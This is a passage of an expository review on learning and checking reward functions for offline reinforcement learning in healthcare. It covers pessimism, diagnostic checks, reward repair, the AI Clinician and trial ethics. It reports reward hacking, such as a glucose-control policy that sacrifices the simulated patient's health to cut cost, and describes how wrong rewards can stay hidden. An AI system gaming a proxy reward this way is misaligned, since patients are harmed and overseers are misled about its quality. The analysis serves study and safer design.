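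Li and colleagues call the cause a "survival instinct", and they prove that it follows from pessimism. A record can't distinguish the reward it contains from another reward that is identical on the recorded actions and terrible everywhere else. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm has to do well under both. A policy that leaves the data would do badly under the second, so the algorithm ends up solving a constrained problem, although nobody wrote the constraint down:

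$$\max_{\pi}\ V_{\tilde r}^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{c}^{\pi} \le 0, \qquad c(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the data never contain } (s,a) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $V_{\tilde r}^{\pi}$ is the policy's value under the possibly wrong reward $\tilde r$, and $V_c^{\pi}$ adds up its visits to unrecorded situations and actions. The constraint covers the whole future, so it rules out a recorded action that leads to an unrecorded situation ten steps later. This is why the resulting policy can be better than imitation.

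Staying inside the data helps only if the policies that do so are good. Li and colleagues call data *positively biased* if every policy that roughly solves the constrained problem, for any of the wrong rewards under consideration, is also close to the best policy under the true reward. Their guarantee requires this bias, enough pessimism, and data that contain what the best policy would do. Data from an optimal policy are positively biased because a policy can stay inside them only by following the optimal one. So are data in which longer recordings tend to be better. For example, a fall ends the hopping robot's episode, so it can stay in familiar situations for long only by staying upright.

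The effect disappears without this bias. The running robot's episodes all last 1,000 steps, and in most cases its policies trained on wrong rewards at best roughly matched imitation. Varied data also weaken the effect, because a policy can then stay within the data in many ways.

The experiments make wrong rewards look somewhat less harmful than they would be in a hospital. Li and colleagues chose the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and reward by running the candidate policies in the simulator and keeping the setting with the best true score, so the settings carried some information about the true reward. They also removed the falls from the hopping and walking data whenever they used a wrong reward, because a policy could otherwise stay within the data by falling over.

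That second change also affects some of the failures. On one walking dataset, conservative Q-learning scored 81.4 with the true reward and 2.0 with a reward of zero. But it scored 2.1 with the true reward when the falls were removed, so the wrong reward probably didn't cause the low score. With the true reward, ATAC did about equally well with and without the falls.

### Protection or concealment

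The invented record of 1,000 patients shows the same effect with a single decision. Each entry below is a success rate, zero, or a reversed success rate, minus the $1/\sqrt{n}$ penalty for having few records.

| Patients and treatment | True success rate | Zero reward | Reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild: fluids | 0.84 | −0.04 | −0.92 |
| Mild: early vasopressor | 0.79 | −0.16 | −1.11 |
| Mild: high dose | 0.68 | −0.32 | −1.32 |
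| Severe: fluids | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| Severe: early vasopressor | 0.42 | −0.08 | −0.58 |

With a reward of zero, the policy gives mild patients fluids and severe patients the early vasopressor, as it does with the true success rates. If those rates hold, 785 of 1,000 patients have a good course, compared with 779 under the doctors. A hospital could train this policy, find that it slightly outperforms the doctors, and credit the reward even though it contains no information. The reversed reward changes the treatment only for severe patients, and 760 of 1,000 patients still have a good course.

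Experts' labels will contain mistakes, so a policy that depends less on them is safer. Li and colleagues also prove that if the data contain only safe states, and some policy can stay within those states, a pessimistic policy will very probably stay safe whatever reward it is trained on. In 16 simulated safety tasks, they deleted every unsafe step from the data and trained ordinary pessimistic algorithms on the rest. But one of these algorithms, ATAC, stayed within the safety limit in only nine tasks.

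The same effect hides errors in the reward that may cause harm later. More varied data give a policy more freedom, so a wrong reward that was harmless with one ward's uniform records could do harm once a team pools records from twenty hospitals. It could also do harm if someone reuses the reward in a simulator, where the data no longer restrict the policy.

Pessimism can also keep a policy from following correct labels. Li and colleagues warn that relabelling data with a different reward can't easily correct a bias in the data. If doctors have long undertreated some group of patients, a strongly pessimistic policy will tend to repeat that care even if experts mark it as poor.

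It isn't obvious which way hospital records are biased. Intensive-care records end early when a patient recovers and also when a patient dies, so a long record isn't a sign of good care. A policy that only tries to remain in familiar intensive-care situations might keep patients there. The result may depend on how the analyst codes the end of each record. Li and colleagues coded success in their robot-arm tasks as a final state where the robot can stay indefinitely, and they note that the data generally have no positive bias without this coding. The hospital equivalent would be to make discharge a permanent state and delete the steps that end in death, but that would reintroduce a reward for survival through the coding.

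### Checks that need no deployment

A team can examine a learned reward in several ways without treating anyone.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Predict held-out comparisons | A poor fit to the kind of pair that experts labelled | Errors where the record is thin or empty |
| Train on constant, reversed or shuffled rewards | A policy whose quality comes from the data | Labels that are consistently wrong |
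| Have experts inspect the reward | Absurd values, even where there are no records | Small errors in how goals trade off |
| Apply the reward at another hospital | Dependence on one hospital's habits | Confounding that both hospitals share |
| Train policies on rival rewards | Decisions that the labels leave open | Errors that all the rivals share |

The second check takes little work and is probably the most neglected. A team can count the patients for whom two policies recommend different treatments, without estimating either policy's value. In the invented record, policies trained on the true and zero rewards agree for all 1,000 patients, while policies trained on the true and reversed rewards differ for 250. If training on shuffled labels hardly changes the recommendations, the labels had little influence on them.

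Shuffling the scores used as labels removed nearly all of the correlation between CN-PR's reward and patients' outcomes, so the reward depends on those labels. Testing whether the treatment choices also depend on them requires training a policy on the reward learned from shuffled scores. A reward can pass both tests and still be wrong, because shuffling also removes the pattern from labels that reflect a shared prejudice.

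Where policies can be scored, Li and colleagues suggest turning the results into a measure of the data's bias:

$$\frac{J^*}{\max\big(J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{reversed}}),\ 0\big)}$$

$J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible score, and $J_{\text{random}}$ now refers to the random reward. If $J^*$ is 100, the ratio is $100/8.5 \approx 12$ for the medium hopping data and $100/51.9 \approx 1.9$ for the varied data. A high ratio means that a good policy is weak evidence that its reward is right. In a hospital, the scores would have to come from off-policy evaluation, which has its own weaknesses.

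#### Looking at the reward

Shin and colleagues mapped the reward they had learned for a ball circling an arena, marking the positions and speeds with the highest values. The map shows whether the reward favours counter-clockwise movement. This check works because the ball's state has only four numbers. CN-PR's state has 48 variables, which gives 1,128 possible two-variable maps, and each map changes with the values of the other 46 variables. Clinicians can look at only a few, so it makes sense to start with the situations and treatments where the new policy differs most from usual care.

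Inspection lets clinicians use knowledge that the record doesn't contain, which no check based on the record can do. One model assigned a reward of 0.0 to giving severe patients the high dose and another assigned −4.0, and no comparison of records could distinguish between them. A clinician who sees that the model with the 0.0 reward ranks an untried high dose above every other treatment for severe patients can object at once. That objection is still an opinion, because nobody has tested the high dose in those patients.

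A reward can also look odd but be harmless, because comparisons between stays of equal length do not determine its overall level. Clinicians should therefore judge how the reward differs between treatments in the same situation, rather than its overall level.

#### Another hospital

Testing the reward at another hospital is most informative when the doctors there treat patients differently. In the version of the invented record with unrecorded frailty, the first hospital mostly kept its vasopressor beds for patients who weren't frail. The learned reward scores the vasopressor higher than fluids for severe patients, and it correctly predicts 60% of the comparisons between a severe patient on the vasopressor and one on fluids, excluding ties.

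Suppose a second hospital has the same mix of patients but assigns its beds without regard to frailty. Fluids would then win 55% of those comparisons, and the reward's accuracy would fall to 45%, exposing the error. A third hospital that reserves its beds as the first does would reproduce the 60% and make the wrong reward look right. For the same reason, the good results of CN-PR's reward in Amsterdam may not show that the reward is right.

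#### Rival rewards

The last check is to train a policy on each of several rewards that fit the labels about equally well, then look for patients whom the policies would treat differently. Experts can concentrate on those patients. If there are none, the remaining uncertainty about the reward may not matter.

Pessimism can spoil this check. The two rewards that gave 0.0 and −4.0 differ on all 250 severe patients, but under either one, a strongly pessimistic algorithm avoids the unrecorded high dose and gives every severe patient the early vasopressor. The policies therefore match, and comparing them doesn't reveal the difference between the rewards. It would make sense to train each policy both with and without pessimism, using the version without it only for diagnosis and never to treat patients.

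The rival reward models also need to differ in more than their random starting weights. They could differ in whether the effects of severity and treatment add or interact, or in whether experts are assumed to judge total reward or regret. Learning the rewards from two sources of labels, such as discharge summaries and direct comparisons by clinicians, would be better still, because their errors are less likely to coincide.

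### Why held-out accuracy is weak evidence

Most studies of reward learning report how well the reward predicts comparisons held out of training. This is a fair test of the reward on recorded behaviour, but the result may not hold when a policy trained on that reward behaves differently.

Only 1% of the patients in the invented record received the high dose, so about 2% of random pairs include one of them. A reward model that misjudges every high-dose patient but predicts all the other pairs correctly is still about 98% accurate. If the model overrates the high dose and a policy trained on it therefore gives that dose to everyone, the misjudged reward applies to every patient. For severe patients, the error wouldn't reduce the accuracy at all.

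More generally, let $e(s,a)$ be the size of the reward's error for an action in a state. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e(s,a)] \ \le\ C\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e(s,a)]$$

where the left side averages over what the policy would do, the right side averages over the data, and $C$ is the concentrability coefficient. For the policy that gives mild patients fluids and severe ones the early vasopressor, $C$ is 1.7, so an average error of 0.05 in the data can grow to at most about 0.09. For the early vasopressor in all patients, $C$ is 18.8 and the error could reach 0.94. For the high dose in all patients, there is no limit.

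These are worst cases, but training for high predicted reward tends to push policies towards them. With the simulated firefighters, for example, rewards learned from fixed comparisons predicted 91.5% of overall preferences but produced useless policies.

Noise in the labels also limits how accurately any reward can predict them. If the two trajectories in a typical pair differ by 1 in total reward, even the true reward predicts only 73% of the labels under the Bradley-Terry model, so 70% accuracy could be excellent. Pairs that contrast a death with a full recovery are easier to predict, so even 90% accuracy on them could mean very little.

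It would be more useful to report accuracy separately for pairs that include the treatments the new policy prefers, along with the number of such pairs. That number is zero for the high dose in severe patients, so readers would know that nobody has tested that part of the reward.

### When cost stands in for health

Simulators allow a stricter test because researchers can write down the intended reward, hide it from training and use it only to score the trained policy. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies on nine flawed rewards, called *proxies*, across four simulated environments, including blood-glucose control. They scored each policy on the intended reward.

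The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, behaviour shifted sharply once the model being trained became capable enough. A proxy can therefore look fine with a small network and fail with a larger one, so a team that checks its reward with a quick, simple policy hasn't shown that the reward is safe for the policy it finally trains.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reuses the glucose task, in which a policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes in an FDA-approved simulator. The intended reward is a standard measure of health risk, and the proxy is the cost of treatment, including insulin and hospital visits. A policy trained on the proxy sacrifices the patient's health to keep costs low.

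Cost is a defensible choice because sick patients end up in hospital and hospitals are expensive. Among recorded patients, the cheaper course may usually be the healthier one too. But optimising for cost can still harm patients. For example, if a unit of insulin cost 1 and a hospital visit cost 100, withholding 30 units would save 30. If that raised the chance of a visit by 20 percentage points, the expected hospital cost would rise by 20, so the policy would save 10 overall while leaving the patient worse off. Few doctors would make that trade, so it rarely appears in their records, and held-out comparisons between their patients would rarely expose the flaw.

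### Repairing the reward with preferences

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which keeps such a proxy and corrects it with preferences. PBRR needs a *reference policy* for comparison, which could be a simple rule or a policy that imitates a few expert examples.

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Run this policy and the reference policy in the simulator, and ask which trajectory in each pair is better.
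3. Learn a correction $g$ to add to the proxy, and repeat.

Each pair compares a reference trajectory with one that the reward ranks highest, so people see the behaviour that the reward currently encourages. The first round of comparisons is a useful test even if nobody intends to correct the reward. If people prefer the reference trajectories, the reward is wrong about the behaviour it most encourages, which is where errors matter most.

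The correction minimises the usual preference loss plus two penalties:

$$L_{\text{pref}}(r_{\text{proxy}} + g)\ +\ \lambda_1\,\underset{\text{proxy ranks correctly}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big]\ +\ \lambda_2\,\underset{\text{proxy ranks wrongly}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\big]$$

The first penalty discourages changes where the proxy already agrees with the labels. The second discourages raising the reward of the better trajectory, so the program mostly lowers the reward of the worse one. If the proxy gives an undertreated patient −20 and the reference patient −30, and people prefer the reference, the program should subtract a little over 10 from the first and leave the second unchanged. Raising the second would also fix the order, but it would teach the policy to copy the reference. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left out the penalties in a small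 gardening task, the policy did this, watering only the few tomatoes that the reference watered.

A good proxy can save many labels. If it ranks one bad option first and the best option second, a single comparison that demotes the bad one is enough, whereas comparing random pairs among $n$ options takes about $n/2$ comparisons on average to do the same. But PBRR can stop too early. Once its policy is better than the reference and the learned reward ranks the two correctly, the labels lead to no further changes, even if a better policy exists. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove only that, with error-free labels based on regret and every relevant pair compared, the policy is at least as good as the reference once it stops changing.

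Across four simulated tasks, PBRR matched or beat methods that learn a reward from scratch and other methods that correct a proxy. In glucose control, its advantage over every alternative was statistically significant in at least one round. PBRR also beat its own reference policies, and a randomly initialised reference worked almost as well as a sensible one. The proxy matters more than the reference, since PBRR didn't reach near-optimal results in a separate gardening experiment where it started from a random reward. A hospital would therefore need to start with a reward that is at least roughly sensible.

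A program generated all the labels from the intended reward. In the gardening task, slightly noisier labels did no harm, but performance dropped when the noise doubled. At that level, a pair previously labelled correctly 90% of the time was labelled correctly only 75% of the time. Clinicians may well disagree that often about close cases.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then tested the repaired rewards by training new policies on them from different random starts, because earlier work had found that rewards learned online can fail to train a second policy even when the first one did well. The repaired glucose reward passed this test. But when they trained the new policies for much longer than during the repair, the policies eventually got worse on the intended reward.

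Their advice is to train a new policy for about as long as the ones used in the repair. This is sensible, but it implies that the repaired reward is reliable only for policies similar to the ones that people compared. They could see the decline because they knew the intended reward. A medical team wouldn't know it, but could ask clinicians to compare how simulated patients fare under the shorter-trained and longer-trained policies. If the clinicians preferred the shorter-trained policy but the learned reward scored the longer-trained one higher, the reward would need another round of repair.

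PBRR runs a new policy in every round, so for patient care it can be used only in a simulator. A team without a simulator could generate the trajectories from a learned dynamics model, as Sim-OPRL does. But if that model failed to predict the harm caused by too little insulin, the clinicians would see a patient who stayed healthy at low cost, and their labels would confirm the flawed reward.

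## Supervised use with real patients and incidents

Testing a policy on records or in a simulator does not show what happens when its choices reach patients. Staff can limit the risk by introducing the policy in steps. They first run it without showing its advice to the people making decisions, then show them the advice but let them reject it, and then compare the policy with usual care in a controlled trial.

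| Step | Evidence about what actions lead to | Evidence about the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Only for actions that staff chose anyway | None, unless experts judge the disagreements |
| Advice | For accepted advice, distorted by who accepts it | Overrides, if the reasons are clear |
| Randomised trial | Undistorted, but only for the strategies compared | Only if people judge the resulting courses of treatment |

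Few systems reach supervised use with real patients. The University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2026) reports that 86 randomised evaluations of machine learning in real clinical settings had been published worldwide up to 2024.

### Silent running

In silent running, the policy receives live data and computes recommendations that the staff on duty never see. This reveals practical faults, such as blood results that arrive too late to use. It also shows how often the policy's recommendations differ from the staff's decisions, and for which patients.

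A disagreement between the policy and the doctors doesn't show who was right. If the policy recommends the high-dose vasopressor for a severe patient and the doctors give the early vasopressor, the team learns only how the patient did on the early vasopressor. After 250 such patients, the team still has no outcome for the high dose. It can check its dynamics model against new patients, but only for treatments that doctors chose.

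Disagreements can still provide evidence about the reward if off-duty experts say which of the two actions they prefer, but their answers depend on their predictions of what the untried action would do.

An ambulance service can at least drive an untried route later and time it, although this doesn't show how the patient would have fared.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known candidate for these steps is the AI Clinician, a sepsis system published in 2018 by a team led from Imperial College London. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes the system as sorting patients into 750 states and picking one of 25 treatment options for each. The researchers wrote the reward by hand, based on survival at 90 days.

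In the validation records, mortality was lower when doctors' doses matched the system's. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care*, a review, took this to suggest that such dosing far exceeds a clinician's lifetime experience. That conclusion is much too strong, because Gottesman and colleagues found a similar pattern for policies that dose at random or never treat patients.

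In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) answered a critique by Jeter and others, who had found that weighted importance sampling usually rated a policy of giving no drugs above the doctors' own. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this estimate uses only untreated patients, who are the healthiest, and that the AI Clinician can't be benefiting in the same way because it gives more vasopressor than doctors do. Their reply is only half convincing because, while it shows that the AI Clinician isn't effectively a no-drug policy, they also concede that the estimator can favour a policy because of which patients it keeps.

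*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises another objection, that common treatments look bad in very ill patients while rare ones can have high but noisy estimates. Komorowski and colleagues had limited the system to relatively frequent actions. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched its recommendation, but in the other 237, nearly a third, the recommended action was rarer.

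They also reported that their dynamics model predicted 22.47% mortality under the doctors' policy, a good fit to the 22.5% in the data. This comparison doesn't test the model's predictions under the new policy.

Later work encoded expert judgement as rules. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four clinical hazards and found that the system made fewer hazardous decisions than clinicians in three of the four scenarios. The team also changed the reward by adding penalties during treatment, according to the University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician*.

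The next step was to run the AI Clinician without showing its recommendations to doctors. The study protocol, Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, covers four intensive-care units in two NHS trusts and aims mainly to confirm that the software works reliably. A follow-up study, XP2, would show live recommendations to doctors at the bedside. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* gives a planned enrolment of 64 and describes the study as preparation for a large randomised trial. It lists XP2 as not yet enrolling, while AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2* lists its status as unknown, with no update since February 2023. These entries don't establish that the bedside study began.

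### Advice that doctors may reject

Once doctors see the advice, patients receive neither the doctors' old policy nor the new one. They receive a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{used}}(a \mid s) = \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, q(a \mid s, b)$$

Here $q(a \mid s,b)$ is the chance that a doctor who sees advice $b$ in state $s$ chooses action $a$. Records contain no information about $q$, so researchers have to measure it with doctors.

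Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, showed written cases to 86 intensive-care doctors. Advice from the AI Clinician shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour compared with those of doctors who saw no advice. Adding an explanation made no substantial difference.

An AI system that can influence doctors is useful only if they reject its bad advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher as the nurse. The researchers invented the AI's advice and made some of it unsafe by recommending extreme doses. Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

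Human oversight helps, but these rates make a rejection hard to interpret. If 10 of 1,000 recommendations are unsafe, doctors would reject about 8 of them, along with 287 safe ones, so only about 3% of rejections would concern unsafe advice. Some of the other rejections may still be sensible, since a safe dose isn't always the best one.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, October 2026) shows how far the mixture can differ from the policy. It used a different system, which recommends the treatment with the lowest predicted mortality. Under importance sampling on 6,928 recorded patients, the system scored higher than the doctors overall, but its advantage was significantly smaller, and may have been negative, in two kinds of complex case.

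The researchers then gave complex written cases to 228 American physicians, and five sepsis experts rated every possible treatment. Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the recommendation. When the recommendation was poor, they often did well by choosing a treatment one step away from it.

Unaided physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, and the difference from 56.3% wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.077). The study is therefore better evidence that doctors can correct weak advice than that the advice improves care. Its expert ratings are evidence about what a reward should favour, but written cases have no outcomes, so they can't be used to measure a treatment's effects.

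With real patients, accepted advice does produce new outcomes, but doctors choose when to accept it, which reintroduces confounding. Suppose a system recommends an early vasopressor for 750 mild patients, and doctors accept it only for the 150 who look worst. Of these, 80% do well, compared with 92.5% of the 600 who receive fluids. If only 70% of the 150 would have done well on fluids, the advice helped them by 10 percentage points, even though the comparison makes it look harmful.

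### A trial within limits

Randomisation solves this problem because chance determines which patients' doctors see the advice. The comparison has to include everyone in each group, whether or not the doctors followed the advice.

Such a trial needs many more patients if doctors accept only some of the advice. In the invented record, 88% of mild patients do well on fluids and 95% on an early vasopressor. If every doctor followed the advice, a trial with about 245 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If doctors accept it only for the 150 in 750 who look worst, the overall gain is 2 percentage points, and the trial needs about 3,800 patients in each group.

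Approved limits, such as a maximum dose, reduce risk but also restrict what researchers can learn from a trial. The brain-stimulation experiment by Gao, Gao and colleagues is a small example with real patients. Clinicians set the range of stimulation in advance, so the results provide little evidence about stimulation outside that range.

Ambulance dispatch needs a different design because sending one ambulance changes which vehicles are free for the next call. A service therefore can't randomise individual calls and treat them as independent. It could instead switch the whole service between two policies, in random order, for a week or a month at a time. Bad weather could still fall mostly under one policy by chance and skew the comparison, so the service would need many periods.

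### When to start vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, studied a narrower decision than the AI Clinician's. Their patients were already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, and the policy decided each hour whether to add a second one, vasopressin. The researchers trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals.

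The learned rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of these patients, compared with the doctors' 31%. It would also have started the drug earlier, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. When doctors acted as the rule recommended, the adjusted odds of death in hospital were 19% lower (95% confidence interval 9% to 27%).

The reward was again hand-written, with fixed weights for death in hospital, blood pressure, lactate, organ failure and the norepinephrine dose. Vasopressin reduces the need for norepinephrine, so if the reward favours lower norepinephrine doses, it favours vasopressin partly for that reason. When the researchers gave every component the same weight, the association with mortality was no longer statistically significant. The result therefore depends on a value judgement about how to weight the components. Preference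 labels could inform that judgement, but they couldn't establish whether vasopressin saves lives.

Confounding is also a concern. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculate that an unrecorded factor could explain the association if it changed both adherence to the rule and mortality by more than 45%. The data didn't include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control. As The Bottom Line's *OVISS* points out, earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant mortality benefit, though they didn't test this rule.

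Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before the learned rule is used at the bedside. Two registered trials test the timing of vasopressin, but not the rule itself. In ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Early versus late adjunctive vasopressin in septic shock*, alerts prompt doctors to start vasopressin when norepinephrine reaches either 10–20 or 20–35 micrograms per minute. For an 80-kilogram patient, the median norepinephrine dose at which vasopressin starts is 16 micrograms per minute under the learned rule and about 30 under doctors' usual practice, so the trial's two groups roughly match the main difference between the rule and the doctors in the records.

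With 300 patients, though, that trial mainly tests whether alerts can produce two groups that start at different times. If an earlier start cut mortality from 40% to 35%, roughly what the records suggest, detecting the difference would take about 1,500 patients in each group. In the other trial, which Syfrah (2024) lists, hospitals alternate monthly between strategies in random order. An ambulance service could use a similar design. The trial was expected to finish collecting its main data in July 2026.

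### Choosing a policy for a new participant

Before a trial begins, someone has to choose which policy each participant will get. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design*, propose a method called FPS for people with no earlier data of their own. It works from what is known on arrival:

1. Divide past participants into groups by their initial states.
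2. Generate artificial trajectories for each group to supplement the small number of real ones.
3. Estimate each candidate policy's advantage over the behaviour policy within each group.
4. Assign a new participant to a group and use that group's best policy.

For a group of $n$ trajectories with importance weights $\rho_i$, the estimated advantage is

$$\hat D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\rho_i - 1)\,R(\tau_i)$$

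Its variance is at most $R_{\max}^2(1/\text{ESS} - 1/n)$, where ESS is the effective sample size and $R_{\max}$ is the largest total reward. For "early vasopressor for everyone" in the invented record, the standard error is therefore at most 0.12 across all patients and 0.15 among mild patients. Dividing patients into groups makes the treatment choice more individual but the estimate less certain. Artificial trajectories may smooth the estimate, but they add no observations of treatments that nobody received.

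The researchers tested FPS with real students in a university statistics course, with approval from an ethics board and oversight by a departmental committee. They used five semesters of data to choose among four tutoring policies for students in the sixth. They report that FPS improved learning, measured by exam scores, by 208% over the lecturers' policy and by 136% over the best choices of existing methods.

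The clearest gains came from two small groups of low performers. These groups, of 12 and 6 students, improved by 24.0 and 31.7 points on the learning scale, with confidence intervals above zero. In the larger groups, of 30 and 92 students, the intervals included zero. The comparison with the lecturers' policy also relies on data from earlier semesters, so differences between cohorts may have contributed to the results.

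The medical test took place only in a sepsis simulator. With 5,000 records, the policies that FPS selected earned an average reward of 0.149, against 0.123 for the best alternative. With 10,000 records, the advantage nearly disappeared (0.130 against 0.129). This suggests that grouping helps most when data are limited, but the advantage was also small with 2,500 records (0.132 against 0.129).

### Rewards that people wrote

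None of these systems learned its reward from preference labels. The AI Clinician used survival, the vasopressin rule used a weighted formula, and the tutoring policies used exam scores. In the brain-stimulation experiment, the step-by-step reward was also a formula, and patients' ratings helped researchers evaluate the policies. The sepsis system in the 2026 advice study ranked treatments by predicted mortality.

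These cases therefore can't show whether a reward learned from comparisons would be reliable in practice. A randomised trial of a policy trained on such a reward could test this directly. Experts would compare pairs of patients, one from each group, without knowing which policy had guided the treatment. Because patients are assigned at random, the win rate would need no importance weights. If the learned reward favours the new policy's courses of treatment and the experts don't, the reward is inaccurate for the behaviour it produced.

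Neither survival alone nor compliance with a guideline would reveal that error. Clinical Trials Arena describes a trial whose goal was guideline compliance, in which a language model gave feedback to physicians who treated 301 patients with sepsis.

### The ethics of testing

One argument against exposing patients to policies learned offline is that the evidence for them is weak. Offline estimates can favour a useless policy, and patients in shock are often too ill to consent to that risk. Festor and colleagues cite an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on past data but worsened outcomes in real use. Doctors can reject advice, but this only partly protects patients, since physicians in the simulated ward failed to stop 17% of the unsafe recommendations.

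Usual care isn't a proven standard either. ClinicalTrials.Veeva reports 48,000 sepsis deaths a year in the UK before the pandemic and describes huge uncertainty about the right doses for individual patients. Patients already receive different treatments depending on who is on duty, and nobody learns much from the variation because doctors don't assign treatments at random. Refusing every trial also harms patients, though no one can identify which ones.

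By rough estimates from the invented record, a trial that gave 245 patients a new policy 7 percentage points worse than usual care would cause about 17 additional bad courses, or fewer if a committee stopped it early. A hospital with 750 such patients a year would have about 52 fewer good courses annually if a policy 7 points better than usual care went untested.

This calculation favours a trial only when success is reasonably likely. Researchers can generate new policies far faster than hospitals can test them, and most may be no better than usual care. Ethics boards usually require *equipoise*, meaning real uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. Starting vasopressin earlier seems to meet that standard, because doctors already vary in when they start it and the doses are familiar. A high dose that no severe patient has ever received would meet it only if researchers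 first had independent grounds to think the dose safe, such as evidence from studies of the drug itself. Not knowing the outcome isn't enough, and a learned reward can't supply those grounds.
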